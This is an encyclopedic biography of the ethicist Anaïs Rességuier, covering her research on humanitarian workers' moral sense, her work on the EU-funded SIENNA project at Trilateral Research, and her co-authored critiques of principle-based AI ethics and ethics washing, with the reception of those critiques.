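# Anaïs Rességuier: from philosophy and humanitarian ethics to AI ethics at Trilateral Research

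## Training in philosophy and research on humanitarian workers, to 2018

Anaïs Rességuier is an ethicist who studied the morals of humanitarian workers at Sciences Po, a Paris university specialising in the social sciences. She later moved to Trilateral Research, a company with branches in the United Kingdom and Ireland that does ethics work in EU-funded technology projects. Her name also appears without accents, as Anais Resseguier.

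She is best known for an article with Rowena Rodrigues, *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020), on the use of ethics as a weak substitute for law. Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University, recommended it to his readers and noted that it had already drawn attention. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) cites it and five other works to support the claim that the principles and practices of ethical AI often fail to prevent harm to society and the environment. Her earlier research on humanitarian workers deals with the related question of what happens to high moral principles when people with a job to do try to apply them.

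### Background

Principle-based ethics, or principlism, guides conduct by general principles such as fairness, transparency and avoiding harm. Its best-known form comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers follow four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. AI guidelines draw heavily on these four. People who disagree about the foundations of morality can often agree on such principles, which is much of their appeal. Principlism is harder to apply when two principles conflict or when a case arises that nobody anticipated.

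The ethics of care starts from particular situations and relationships rather than impartial principles. *Répondre à la vulnérabilité* (2015), an article in a journal of French philosophy, traces it to the United States in the early 1980s, and above all to Carol Gilligan's book *In a Different Voice* (1982). On this account, rationalist moral philosophers left no place for feelings and so overlooked human vulnerability, which care ethicists put at the centre. But caregivers usually have more power than the people they care for. In *Vulnérabilité et dépendance*, the French sociologist Patricia Paperman discusses this asymmetry and compares several attempts to rethink autonomy and dependence within actual care relationships.

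A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) reviews research projects for ethical problems. People disagree about how much policing it should do. UCLouvain's *The IACCHOS Institute’s Research Ethics Committee* approvingly quotes Éric Gagnon, who wants committees to encourage reflection throughout a project "rather than to control researchers".

In an EU-funded project, a group of universities, companies and other bodies shares a grant from the European Commission. One such project, irecs, set out to improve the skills of ethics reviewers. According to Radboud University's *Visualisation of research ethics*, the University of Bonn leads it and 18 European institutes take part. The partners must submit reports, called deliverables, to the Commission. *Enhancing legal frameworks at the national and international level* (Vinders, 2023), for example, is Deliverable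 5.2 of the TechEthos project, which posted it on its website as a draft awaiting the Commission's review. Projects also produce ordinary journal articles, often with many authors. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists one irecs article with eleven authors, including Rességuier. Her own contribution to such work is hard to isolate.

### Academic training

Very little about Rességuier's education is on the public record. She holds a doctorate, as shown by the "PhD" after her name on the title slide of *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research* (Rességuier, 2023), a talk she gave at a workshop near Paris. The programme by the workshop's organisers, the computer science team Comète (2023), confirms the talk and her place at Trilateral Research but gives no biography. The subject, title, supervisor, institution and date of her doctorate are unknown, as are any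 earlier degrees.

The catalogue record for her 2018 article on humanitarian workers lists her affiliation as CEVIPOF, the political research centre that Sciences Po runs with the CNRS, France's national research organisation. She could have held that affiliation as a doctoral student, a postdoctoral fellow or a permanent researcher. Sciences Po is the obvious guess for where she took her doctorate, but the affiliation does not confirm it. The interviews for the article date from 2014 and the article itself from January 2018, a gap that would fit a reworked thesis chapter or a postdoctoral project about equally well.

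The best evidence of Rességuier's training in philosophy is in her writing. *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* cites "Modern Moral Philosophy", the 1958 essay in which Elizabeth Anscombe attacked what she called the law conception of ethics, the view that ethics consists of law-like commands. Few people outside moral philosophy would cite Anscombe in an article about technology policy. The citation suggests that Rességuier had read moral philosophy, but it doesn't show whether her degrees were in philosophy, political theory or something else.

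### The article on humanitarian workers

Humanitarian organisations claim to stand above private and political interests in order to save lives and relieve suffering. They usually express this claim as four principles: relieving suffering wherever it occurs (humanity), giving aid by need alone (impartiality), not taking sides in a conflict (neutrality), and keeping free of the aims of governments and other powers (independence). People have long disputed whether agencies follow these principles, or could, since most agencies depend on money from states and need permission to work from whoever controls the territory.

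*The Moral Sense of Humanitarian Actors: An Empirical Exploration* (Rességuier, 2018), published in the journal *Disasters*, draws on interviews in Beirut to examine how humanitarian workers relate to the moral stance of humanitarianism in their everyday jobs. Rességuier did not set out to settle the dispute over whether that stance is legitimate.

Systematic research on the ethics of humanitarian work is scarce, and much of the literature consists of field workers' own recollections. Setting aside the question of legitimacy also has a practical advantage, because an interviewer can listen to a worker who believes in the neutrality of aid without first deciding whether the belief is true. However, this means that the article does not judge the agencies. Readers who think humanitarian neutrality is a fiction will also want to know what difference the workers' sincere attachment to it makes,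 which cannot be learned from a study with this design.

Rességuier describes her subject as a neglected reality for which she had to develop her own tools. The main one is a distinction between the "moral culture" of the humanitarian sector and the "moral sense" of its workers. Roughly, moral culture is the set of values that organisations share and pass on to their staff, and moral sense is how an individual worker relates to those values.

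Suppose an aid worker has to tell a family that it falls just short of the threshold for cash assistance. The sector's justification is that money should go to those in greatest need and that a scoring rule prevents favouritism. The worker might accept that justification, resent it, or apply the rule and then spend half an hour finding the family help elsewhere. Someone who studied only the moral culture would record the rule and the reasons for it, but would miss that half hour, which belongs to the worker's moral sense.

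Francis Hutcheson and other eighteenth-century British philosophers used "moral sense" for a faculty by which people perceive right and wrong. Rességuier seems to mean something less private, a relation between a person and an institution, since she speaks of a moral sense "vis-à-vis" the sector's moral culture. On that reading, the same person might well show a different moral sense in a different line of work.

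One of her findings is that the sector's moral culture is built around "concern for persons in need". Aid agencies could have organised their morality around rights or solidarity between equals instead, and either would put the recipient in a different position. People in need, as objects of concern, mostly have to wait for others to act, whereas a right would let them demand what they are due.

Rességuier goes on to analyse how the humanitarian sector and its workers handle unequal relationships, which she treats as a daily matter. The most obvious is between the person who hands out aid and the person who receives it. Arnaud Dandoy, writing in Alternatives Humanitaires, examined another, between humanitarian workers and their local staff. He suggested that the workers themselves may provoke some of the hostility they meet, because they hold a socially dominant position over the local people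 they employ. Dandoy approached this through the ethics of care, as Paperman did the unequal positions of carer and cared-for.

Dandoy treats the conduct of humanitarian workers as a possible source of the problem, whereas Rességuier's stated aim is to "valorise" their creativity in ordinary practice and to explore what might threaten it. By creativity she appears to mean that workers not only carry out the sector's values but also work out, case by case, what those values require of them. If she is right, an agency that wants its staff to behave well has to leave them some room for judgement as well as giving them codes and training.

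This aim is slightly at odds with the decision not to assess the humanitarian stance, because wanting readers to value what workers do implies a favourable view of part of it. That doesn't amount to endorsing the whole sector, and it isn't a fault in an interpretive study. But creativity can go wrong. A worker who gets around the rules for one deserving family may be doing an injustice to the next family on the list, and the principle of impartiality exists partly to prevent that.

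### How far the interviews can carry the argument

The interviews all come from Beirut in a single, unusual year. In Lebanon, the UN refugee agency had registered a million refugees from the Syrian war by April 2014. This made Beirut a good place to meet humanitarian workers, but a worker based in a capital with functioning banks and hospitals lives differently from one in a remote camp or a besieged town. Rességuier makes the largest inference in her argument when she generalizes from these interviews to the moral culture of "the sector". The inference is reasonable because agencies share principles, training and staff across countries, but interviews in a single city cannot confirm it.

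Her summary of the study does not include the number of people she interviewed, or their nationalities, employers and jobs. These details matter because a Lebanese driver and a foreign head of mission are on different sides of the inequalities she was analysing. For comparison, *Moral experiences of humanitarian health professionals caring for patients who are dying* draws on interviews with 23 health professionals, 11 of whom had also been policy-makers in a humanitarian organisation. A researcher can discover previously undescribed ways of relating to a moral ideal with a group of about that size, but cannot estimate how common each one is or whether it is related to nationality or rank.

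Interviews are also limited as evidence of conduct because they record only what people say about themselves, and humanitarian workers have strong reason to present their dealings with vulnerable people in a good light. Someone who followed the same workers for a month might see behavior that the interviews missed.

The most serious limit of Rességuier's research is that her evidence on how humanitarian workers handle unequal relationships comes from the stronger party. She describes her work as studying humanitarian ethics from the perspective of humanitarian actors, which is a legitimate choice for a study of their moral sense. But refugees who had asked the same workers for help might have found their behaviour tactful or condescending, or might not have noticed it. Her conclusions about the workers' creativity are safest as conclusions about how the workers understand what they do.

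None of this is a serious weakness in a study that Rességuier presents as exploratory. Its main contribution is its concepts, which other researchers can test by applying them to another emergency, adding observation to interviews and including aid recipients.

### What returns in the writing on AI

Two concerns of the 2018 article reappear in Rességuier's later work. This connection is an interpretation, since neither the abstract of the 2020 article nor her 2023 slides mention humanitarian work.

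One continuity is the interest in ethics as something people do in their work. In the 2023 slides, Rességuier divides ethics into norms and an "ongoing process of attention & reflection". The process produces and transforms the norms, which in turn shape the process. This division resembles the earlier pair of moral culture and moral sense. In both cases, people have to work out what a set of declared values means in practice. The two pairs don't match exactly, since a moral sense belongs to an individual worker, while a process of reflection can belong to a committee or a whole project. The later phrase "ethics as attention" also recalls Beirut.

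The other is unequal power. Rességuier lists inattention to context and the failure to question power relations among the signs of weak ethical reflection about AI. The move from humanitarian work to AI matters here, though, because an aid worker and a refugee usually meet, and the worker can adjust a tone of voice, explain a refusal or come back the next day. An engineer who builds a system for screening benefit claims may never meet a claimant, and some claimants will not know that the system exists. What the workers in Beirut could teach about handling inequality face to face does not transfer easily to people who never see each other. This may be one reason the later writing gives much more space to law and formal requirements.

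Rességuier's tone also became more critical. In 2018 she declined to judge the institution she was studying and wanted to bring out the merits of the people inside it. Two years later, she and Rodrigues openly objected that industry could manipulate ethics for its own ends.

There is little evidence from 2018 that the ethics of care shaped the whole sequence of Rességuier's work. The phrase "concern for persons in need" and the interest in asymmetrical relationships both resemble care ethics, but her abstract does not mention it, and her article's keywords are humanitarian ethics, humanitarian actors, moral culture and moral sense. The abstract and keywords show only that she was working on problems that care ethicists also worked on.

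## Joining Trilateral Research and the 2020 article on toothless AI ethics

Trilateral Research, Rességuier's next known employer, was founded in 2004. It carries out research, advises clients and develops software. Its teams combine ethicists, lawyers, technology designers and specialists in social problems such as the protection of civilians in conflict, a subject close to her research in Beirut. Public grants fund part of the work. In *Trilateral Research creates new opportunities in the South East* (2021), Ireland's Department of Enterprise announced that the company had won €1.23 million of EU funding for research on climate policy, cyber-crime and misinformation. The company planned ten new jobs, in addition to the 40 it had announced the year before.

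Trilateral also sells to clients, and its profile on an events website, b2match's *Trilateral Research*, advertises "Responsible AI" products and services in AI governance, data protection and cybersecurity. The company therefore has a commercial interest in other organisations spending money on ethics, and a firm that helps clients comply with the law also stands to gain from stricter law. These interests are relevant when an ethicist at such a firm recommends more and better ethics, but they don't undermine the criticism of industry that Rességuier published while working on EU projects.

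Rességuier probably joined Trilateral Research between 2018 and 2020, but no public source gives the date or her first post there. The catalogue record of her January 2018 article lists her at Sciences Po. By 2020 she was publishing as a researcher on SIENNA, an EU-funded project in which Trilateral was a partner, and a March 2021 project report lists her under the company's name.

### The SIENNA project

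SIENNA ran from 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2021 and dealt with the ethics of human genomics, human enhancement (the use of technology to improve people's abilities), and AI and robotics. The University of Twente in the Netherlands coordinated it. The EU paid the full cost of €3,996,787.50, according to CORDIS's *Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact*.

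Eleven core partners and two associates planned to survey the public in 11 countries, convene panels of citizens in five, interview experts and hold workshops. The plan in CORDIS's *Fostering a future that aligns with human rights and societal values* lists one of the three areas as "human-machine interaction technologies such as robots and smart devices", rather than AI. In the final summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, this area had become "artificial intelligence & robotics". The European Commission had signed the grant in April 2017, two years before its own expert group published guidelines on AI, so the debate had barely begun when the partners wrote their plan and grew while they worked.

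For each technology, the partners agreed to produce guidelines for research ethics committees, codes of conduct for researchers and proposals for revising existing ethical and legal frameworks. The EU was thus funding SIENNA to write more of the kind of document that Rességuier and Rodrigues would soon criticise.

Trilateral was fairly central to the project. Twente coordinated it "with support from" the company, according to Uppsala University's *SIENNA* (2017), and Trilateral's staff led some of the reports. One of these, *Sustainability report* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues, 2021), covered how to keep the project's codes and networks in use after the funding ended. Its four lead contributors all came from Trilateral, with Rodrigues named first and Rességuier second.

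### Rowena Rodrigues

Rowena Rodrigues works on legal and human rights issues in AI. Rodrigues (2020), in *Legal and human rights issues of AI*, surveyed problems such as opaque algorithms, discrimination, the lack of ways to contest a decision and liability for damage, and connected them through the idea of vulnerability. Rodrigues was still at Trilateral in October 2025, according to a message to a University of Nottingham mailing list (Stahl, 2025, *Trilateral Research*).

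CORDIS credits eight peer-reviewed articles to SIENNA, three about AI and the rest about genetics. Rodrigues wrote one of the AI articles alone and the other two with Rességuier, so all three came from two people at a private company. The pairing also suits the 2020 article, which is about where ethics stops and law should begin. It is unknown which of them contributed which part.

### The argument of the article

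When *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* came out in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2020, many kinds of organisations had already published principles for AI, including the European Commission's expert group, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Google. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) put the number from government agencies alone at more than 50. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, whom Munn cites, reduced the values that recur in such documents to five: the four principles of medical ethics plus "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

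Rességuier and Rodrigues object to the form of AI guidelines more than to the values in them. In *Ethics as attention to context* (2021), they restate their argument that these guidelines rest on a "law conception of ethics", which treats ethics as a softer replica of law. Like a statute, a guideline lays down in general terms what people must and must not do, but no parliament has passed it and no court applies it.

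Anscombe had used the phrase for a somewhat different purpose. She argued that words such as "obligation" and the moral "ought" had made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver, and that modern philosophers kept using them after dropping that belief. She compared this to a society that still called people criminals after abolishing and forgetting its criminal law and courts. Her complaint was about the meaning of moral language, not about actual legislation.

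Rességuier and Rodrigues take from Anscombe the general view of ethics as a set of commands and apply it to a practical problem, the use of ethics where there ought to be law. The borrowing is loose, but it works. A company that announces that its systems "shall be fair" has written something like a statute with no legislator behind it, which is close to the oddity Anscombe noticed. She proposed setting aside talk of obligation and returning to the study of human psychology and the virtues. Rességuier and Rodrigues include virtue ethics among the theories AI ethicists should draw on, but they rely much more on the ethics of care.

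This kind of ethics appeals to industry because principles leave companies more leeway than legislation, which may set hard limits on what they can develop or sell. A company that wants to avoid such limits will prefer principles, and may offer them to politicians as a reason not to legislate. Critics call this ethics washing, after greenwashing, because the company uses ethical declarations to look responsible while avoiding binding rules.

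Some direct evidence for this came from the Commission's expert group, which had 52 members, worked for more than nine months and published its guidelines in April 2019. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta reported that industry representatives had succeeded in deleting the unalterable principles from the text. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, went further in a newspaper article, and the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019) quoted with approval his charge that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time".

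These accounts are credible, but they all concern one committee. Metzinger was a disappointed member, and Häggström had worked with him on passages that the group did not adopt. The accounts support the claim that companies weakened one important document. The broader claim that companies promote ethics to hold off regulation is much harder to prove, because it concerns motives across a whole industry.

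Later events also complicate it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties by level of risk and bans some uses. If companies had hoped that guidelines would make a law unnecessary, they failed in Europe, though they may have gained time. The Act's preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines, so legislators drew on the document that Metzinger had condemned as a distraction.

Part of the argument would hold even if every company were sincere. In Segerdahl's summary, the main problem with a law conception of ethics is that it does not help people think clearly about new situations. People write lists of principles with certain cases in mind, but AI keeps producing others, such as new ways for governments and companies to monitor people or new forms of dependence on machines.

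The "teeth" in the title are a constantly renewed ability to see what is new, which Rességuier and Rodrigues want to give back to ethics. They think that ethicists need to work closely with social scientists to acquire it. They leave teeth in the usual sense, the power to punish those who break a rule, to the law. Their 2021 article develops this view of ethics into a proposal for ethics as attention to context.

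### An example: facial recognition

Suppose a city council is considering banning live facial recognition in public places. The company that supplies the police responds by publishing a commitment to fairness, transparency and accountability, and asks the council to wait and see how it performs.

Suppose also that the company keeps its word. It has read "Gender Shades", a study which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked best on white men and worst on black women. It retrains its software on more varied faces until the error rates are equal. It puts up signs near the cameras and names an executive who will answer complaints.

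The company has now done what it promised, and the police can identify everybody at a demonstration with equal accuracy. The council still doesn't know whether the police should be able to do that. The company could follow every principle without asking whether the system should exist, because the principles only covered how to run it well. Rességuier and Rodrigues quote a similar warning from the campaign group Access Now, that an "ethics"-based approach to facial recognition would expose millions of people to possible human rights violations with little or no recourse.

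A ban would settle the council's question, and a citizen could go to court if the police ignored it. But if the ban covers only the police, a chain of shops could install the same cameras and pass on what they find. Some patients might stop visiting a clinic because its entrance is in view of a camera. The error rates would not show this, and the people drafting the ban may not have thought of it. Someone has to notice that patients are staying away before anyone can make a rule about it, and this is the kind of work Rességuier and Rodrigues want ethics to do.

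The same case shows how much they still need the law. A receptionist or sociologist who notices the missing patients cannot move the camera without the backing of a regulator, a court or a manager who is willing to listen.

### Reception and objections

Segerdahl agreed with the article and wanted to take it further. He wrote that working with social scientists is fine, but that they too have established methods and theories, and that people who are comfortable in their professional competence may fail to see the unexpected. He therefore argued that an ethics that renews our ability to see must be philosophical, meaning that its practitioners question their own disciplines and think for themselves.

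He has a point, since a sociologist who has studied policing for twenty years may see in the cameras only what that experience has taught them to expect. But it is hard to organise a project around the advice to "think for yourself", and harder to check that people have followed it. Segerdahl works at the Uppsala centre whose researchers led SIENNA's work on genomics, so his praise is useful for explaining the article but is weaker evidence of how outsiders received it.

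His version also makes a difficulty in the original clearer. If a company can claim to be fair without changing anything, it can also claim to be attentive, perhaps even more easily. Journalists and employees can hold a company to a published principle, but a promise to stay alert to new situations gives them almost nothing to hold it to. Rességuier and Rodrigues can fairly reply that they never meant attention to replace regulation, but then their proposal protects against ethics washing only where legislators regulate.

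Luke Munn, a researcher at Western Sydney University, cites the article in a much harsher attack that calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless, he argues, because everyone can interpret them to suit themselves. The oil and gas industry, for instance, promotes its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. The principles are isolated because the companies and university courses that produce engineers mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects, but gave it no power to veto any of them.

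Munn relies on Rességuier and Rodrigues for this last charge, but he uses only half of their argument. He takes from them the point that ethics has no teeth because people are using it in place of regulation, and by teeth he means penalties. He leaves out the other kind of teeth, the ability to see what is new. A reader who knew Rességuier and Rodrigues's 2020 article only through Munn might think that they had given up on ethics, when they were trying to rescue it.

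Munn adds evidence about practice. In one experiment he cites, researchers explicitly told software engineering students and professional developers to consider their profession's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group. In another study, researchers interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All of them said ethics was important, but none said their development work took it into account. Both findings are evidence against the idea that a document alone will change behaviour. Neither study tested a guideline that a customer had written into a contract or that a regulator inspected.

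Munn goes further, saying that principles are dangerous because they take money and expertise from better projects. This assumes a fixed budget for making AI less harmful, which he does not show exists. A company that had never written any principles might have spent nothing on audits either. Resseguier and Rodrigues are more moderate, holding that principles have value but are not enough on their own.

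Munn agrees with Rességuier and Rodrigues on remedies more than their papers' titles suggest. All three recommend "datasheets", a proposal by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues that the makers of a dataset should document where it came from and what it is suitable for. Munn treats datasheets as an alternative to ethical principles, while Rességuier and Rodrigues treat them as an example of ethics done properly, so part of the dispute is over what "ethics" means.

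Guidelines also deserve a better defence than either article gives them. A document's opening principles sometimes have to be vague, but detailed requirements further down can make up for it. For example, fairness can place two reasonable demands on a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend: a given score should correspond to the same risk in both groups it is used on, and people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, the program cannot in general meet both demands. No definition of fairness removes this conflict, but a good guideline can require the developer to choose between the demands, give reasons and publish the choice. An outsider can then check whether the developer has done so.

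Whether a guideline is enforced depends on the institutions around it, and those can change. A doctor's code of ethics contains principles as general as any in AI ethics, but a doctor who seriously violates it can lose the licence to practise. The code and the law support each other, and doctors also use their ethics to criticise laws that they think harm patients. This is a problem for any view that sharply separates ethics, as a source of insight, from the law and its penalties.

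It is less of a problem for Rességuier and Rodrigues than for Munn, because they object to ethics as a substitute for law, and a code that a licensing body enforces doesn't replace law. But AI has no equivalent of the medical licence, so an engineer dismissed by one company for raising an objection, or for failing to raise one, can do the same work at another. Publicly funded research is one of the few areas where an ethics body can already demand changes, and the European Commission has used SIENNA's proposals in its ethics review of such research.

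## SIENNA's guidance and the 2021 proposal for ethics as attention to context

By April 2020 the campaign group Algorithm Watch had listed 160 ethical guidelines for AI, and the experts whom SIENNA consulted advised against adding another set of high-level principles. They wanted detailed guidance that people could use at work, so the partners changed the task. Rességuier, Brey and colleagues sent the result, *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics*, to the European Commission on 26 February 2021 as Deliverable 5.4.

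### The documents in Deliverable 5.4

The deliverable has a short main report and six annexes, which the partners designed to circulate separately. Rességuier is listed first among the lead contributors to the whole deliverable, ahead of Philip Brey, Brandt Dainow and Anna Drozdzewska of the University of Twente. The names on the individual annexes show more clearly who did what.

| Annex | Lead contributor | Other contributors | Subject |
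|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder Strategy for Ethical AI and Robotics | Brey | Rességuier | Who can promote ethical AI, and by what methods |
| Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use | Brey | Dainow | Ethical tasks for each stage of building and using a system |
| Industry Education and Buy-In for AI Ethics | Dainow | Brey | Certificates for products and staff |
| Research Ethics Guidelines for AI | Brey | None | 27 guidelines for researchers and ethics committees |
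| AI Ethics Education, Training and Awareness Raising | Brey | Dainow | Teaching in universities, industry and public life |
| Ethics as Attention to Context | Rességuier | Rodrigues, Nicole Santiago | An alternative to relying on principles |

The annexes are not entirely consistent on labelling. In the strategy, Brey and Rességuier write that no product is "ethical" in itself and that they are offering a method rather than a label. In the annex on industry, Dainow and Brey propose a label, modelled on the EU's energy labels, that would let buyers judge a product's ethical status "at a glance".

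They also describe developers differently. Brey and Rességuier want guidance to support the ethical sense that developers already have, whereas Brey and Dainow warn managers that engineers may find even thinking about ethics "difficult or even unpleasant". Brey co-wrote both, so the difference looks more like an unsettled question than a dispute. The question is whether developers mainly need requirements to meet or the ability to judge for themselves, and it also underlies Rességuier's own annex.

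A month later, *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Rességuier and colleagues, 2021) listed what the partners had done to get each document used. They had trained Commission staff in ethics by design on 4 March and the Commission's outside ethics experts the next day. The text on attention had gone through a public consultation and become a journal article.

### The workshops and the Commission's guidance

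About twenty outsiders attended an online workshop on 8 and 9 September 2020 (the sustainability plan gives the dates as 9 and 10 September). They came from Facebook, Google, Microsoft, UNESCO, the European Commission, the European Parliament, universities and professional bodies. On 9 September they heard an early version of Rességuier's annex, then called "Critical Insights from the Social Sciences and Humanities for the Ethics of AI".

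The published article includes several of their comments. One participant said that AI ethics should learn from bioethics, where critics had already found the four principles too abstract and too far from particular cases. Another asked for protection for whistle-blowers. The project also consulted someone from a large technology company, who warned against the ethicist "coming on high horse" to tell engineers what to do.

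On 26 and 27 October, SIENNA's partners met members of European research ethics committees to discuss what guidance the committees needed. Rességuier and Rodrigues concluded from this meeting that even good guidelines need people with the expertise to apply them to a particular project. In the public consultation that followed in January 2021, three named people, two of them from universities, commented on the text about attention.

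Hardly anyone on these lists spoke for people subject to AI systems they had not chosen. ANEC, which represents consumers when industry sets technical standards, came closest. SIENNA had also surveyed the public, but answering a survey gives people much less influence than discussing a draft. This fits poorly with the article's advice to almost all its audiences, which is to engage more with the communities AI affects.

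The Commission drew mainly on ethics by design. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) adapted it for researchers applying for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme. Albena Kuyumdzhieva, a Commission official who had attended the September workshop, coordinated the work. The guidance combines results from SIENNA and a related project, SHERPA. It is neither mandatory nor official EU guidance, and its acknowledgements do not mention Rességuier.

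Dainow and Brey start from six principles, including fairness and transparency, derive requirements from them and set tasks for each stage of development. The Commission thus took up the part of SIENNA's work closest to the approach Rességuier was criticising. This is understandable, because an official reading a grant application can check a plan to test for bias more easily than a promise to pay attention to context.

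### Why principles leave things out

The article version of *Ethics as attention to context* came out in March 2021 on Open Research Europe, the Commission's platform for research it has funded. A revised version followed on 13 December. In 2020 Rességuier and Rodrigues had objected that AI guidelines imitate law. Here they argued that principle-based ethics is abstract by nature, because a philosopher has to set aside the differences between people's situations to reach a principle that holds for everyone.

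Their main example is the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, sex or wealth. Rességuier and Rodrigues connect this to what Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere", a standpoint that belongs to nobody. They argue that an ethics that begins by setting aside race, sex and wealth is badly equipped to deal with technology that harms people on those grounds.

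This is a little unfair to Rawls. He wanted people to choose rules without knowing their own place in society so that they would protect the weak, since anyone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to want rules that help the poor. The people behind his veil of ignorance also know general facts about how societies work. A more defensible criticism is that his method gives designers a reason to protect whoever is worst off but doesn't help them find out who that is, so a designer could accept his theory and still not know about the people who label the data.

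Those people, known as micro-workers, prepare and check data for AI systems through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for very low pay and without social security. Rességuier and Rodrigues cite them to criticise what they call the "immaterial narrative", the idea that AI has no physical existence and therefore no physical consequences. The word "cloud" likewise makes people forget the data centres and the electricity they consume. By this argument, an abstract ethics is especially unsuited to an industry that already hides its material side.

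In the Commission's guidance, Dainow and Brey start from principles, yet they require developers to consider the environmental effects of a system and its supply chain, including the materials and how to dispose of them. So principle-based ethics can deal with material harm. But their requirements on well-being cover safety at work without mentioning what micro-workers earn. Principles seem to work well enough for the harms their writers had in mind, a more modest conclusion than Rességuier and Rodrigues draw.

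### Attention in practice

Rességuier and Rodrigues want people to pay attention both to how a system is made, including where its data came from, and to where it will be used. They take from the ethics of care the idea that this attention must cover power relations between social groups as well as relations between individuals. They also borrow the term "privilege hazard" from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism*. It refers to the tendency of well-educated and respected people, ethicists as much as engineers, to miss oppression that they do not suffer.

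*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, a later article with a similar argument, gives the example of university admissions. A student with average grades from a school short of good teachers and supplies may have shown more determination than one with high grades from a better school, but software that compares only grades will not account for this.

Rességuier and Rodrigues use health data as one example. White men are over-represented in it, so a system that learns from it may serve women and non-white patients badly. They give this only a sentence, but a hypothetical case can illustrate it. Suppose a hospital wants software to spot heart attacks, and has records of 7,000 men and 3,000 women who came in with chest pain. One in ten of each had a heart attack. The doctors, who had learned the symptoms mostly from male patients, recognised 95% of the men's heart attacks but only 70%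 of the women's.

Dainow and Brey require researchers to explain how they will make their data representative. The developers therefore obtain another 4,000 women's records from similar hospitals, and now have 7,000 of each sex. But the doctors at those hospitals made the same mistakes. The data now wrongly lists 210 women as not having had a heart attack, up from 90, and the proportion is still 30%. Although the data is balanced, the software will still learn to miss heart attacks in women as the doctors did.

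To find the problem, the developers would have to ask how doctors produced the records and learn about the emergency department where the software will run. If nurses there have two minutes for each patient, a low score may end an examination they would otherwise have continued. Power matters as well, because a woman sent home will probably never learn that software gave her a low score, while the seller can truthfully advertise high overall accuracy.

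A conscientious team could reach the same conclusion from Dainow and Brey's guidance, which also asks researchers to document how they will identify bias in their data, but the team would need someone who knows how doctors diagnose women. Rességuier and Rodrigues therefore endorse Peter Asaro's proposal, made in an article about predictive policing, to put subject experts and critical social scientists on design teams. This may be the most useful part of the idea of attention, because it is easier for a hospital to hire a cardiologist than to make its programmers attentive.

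### Normative capacity and the recommendations

Rességuier and Rodrigues themselves raise the objection that if ethics depends on the details of each situation, it is hard to see how anyone could give general guidance about it. They reply that their recommendations help people develop the ability to find the right action, rather than prescribing it.

They call this ability "normative capacity", a term from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who had also trained as a doctor. Canguilhem thought that a healthy organism can set new norms for itself when its surroundings change, while a sick one can cope only with a narrow range of conditions. Similarly, a developer who can only work through a checklist will manage only until something unexpected comes up.

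The reply is sound but limited. A driving instructor can tell every learner to check the mirrors without knowing what will be in them, and advice about where to look in AI development can be similarly general. General principles and local knowledge can also work together. The review *Toward Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Long-Term Care* found four papers that recommend combining them. In this approach, experts set the principles and build them into the general design, and individual users' views then shape how the system applies them.

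Rességuier and Rodrigues also have some evidence that developers want to use their own judgement. In a survey by Catherine Miller and Rachel Coldicutt, 79% of technology workers agreed that it is important to consider the consequences of new technology for people and society, and 81% of those in AI wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products. Agreeing with the first statement commits a person to nothing, as the interviews that Munn cites suggest. The second figure is better evidence because it suggests that employers are not giving their staff the time or the means to assess those effects.

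The article ends with recommendations for six groups, including these:

- AI ethicists should draw on theories beyond principlism, including Spinozist ethics, and should consider micro-workers when they assess a system's effects.
- Companies should set up research ethics committees, make it safe for staff to blow the whistle or join a union, and be honest about what their products cannot do.
- Researchers and developers should consider not building a system if its problems are too severe and too hard to reduce. They should also report harmful systems to regulators, civil society organisations or databases of AI incidents.
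- Policy-makers should protect whistle-blowers and encourage or require assessments of a system's effects before, during and after its use.
- Public funding bodies should pay for social science research on the effects of AI.
- Teachers of science and engineering should explain that technology is never neutral, and use actual cases of harm.

Some of these do what the authors promise. Protecting whistle-blowers, for example, leaves employees free to decide what is worth reporting. Rességuier and Rodrigues mention the Google staff who protested against Project Maven, the company's work on AI for American military drones. But an instruction to report harmful systems is an ordinary duty, much like those in the guidelines they criticise. This doesn't contradict their position, since they never proposed to abolish principles, but it makes the line between enabling people and telling them what to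 do less clear than their reply suggests.

The boldest recommendation is to consider not building a system, but it appears only in the list for researchers and developers. A programmer can argue against a product or refuse to work on it, but usually the company or whoever is paying has the power to cancel it. On this point, companies and funders get only the milder reminder that technology cannot solve every social problem.

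This points to a wider difficulty with relying on developers' judgement. Mühlhoff (2025) wants even the definition of AI to help people think critically about business models, capital interests and inequality. Rességuier and Rodrigues share that concern with power, but a developer with good judgement may see how a business model causes harm and still have no say in it.

### The referees and the 2023 chapter

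Open Research Europe publishes articles first and then has named referees review them in public. The referees were Mathieu Corteel of Sciences Po, Marcello Ienca of ETH Zurich and Nathalie Grandjean of the University of Namur. One approved the article and two approved it with reservations, meaning they asked for changes but did not reject it. Grandjean (2021), in *Referee report*, reviewed the March version. The revised version that Rességuier and Rodrigues published in December has the same overall result.

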